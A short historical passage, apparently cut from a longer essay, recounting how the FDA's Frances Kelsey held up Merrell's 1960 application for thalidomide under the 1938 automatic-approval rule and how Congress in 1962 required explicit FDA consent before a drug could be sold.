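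American drug law once had the same gap. Under a 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required the FDA's explicit consent before a new drug could be sold.
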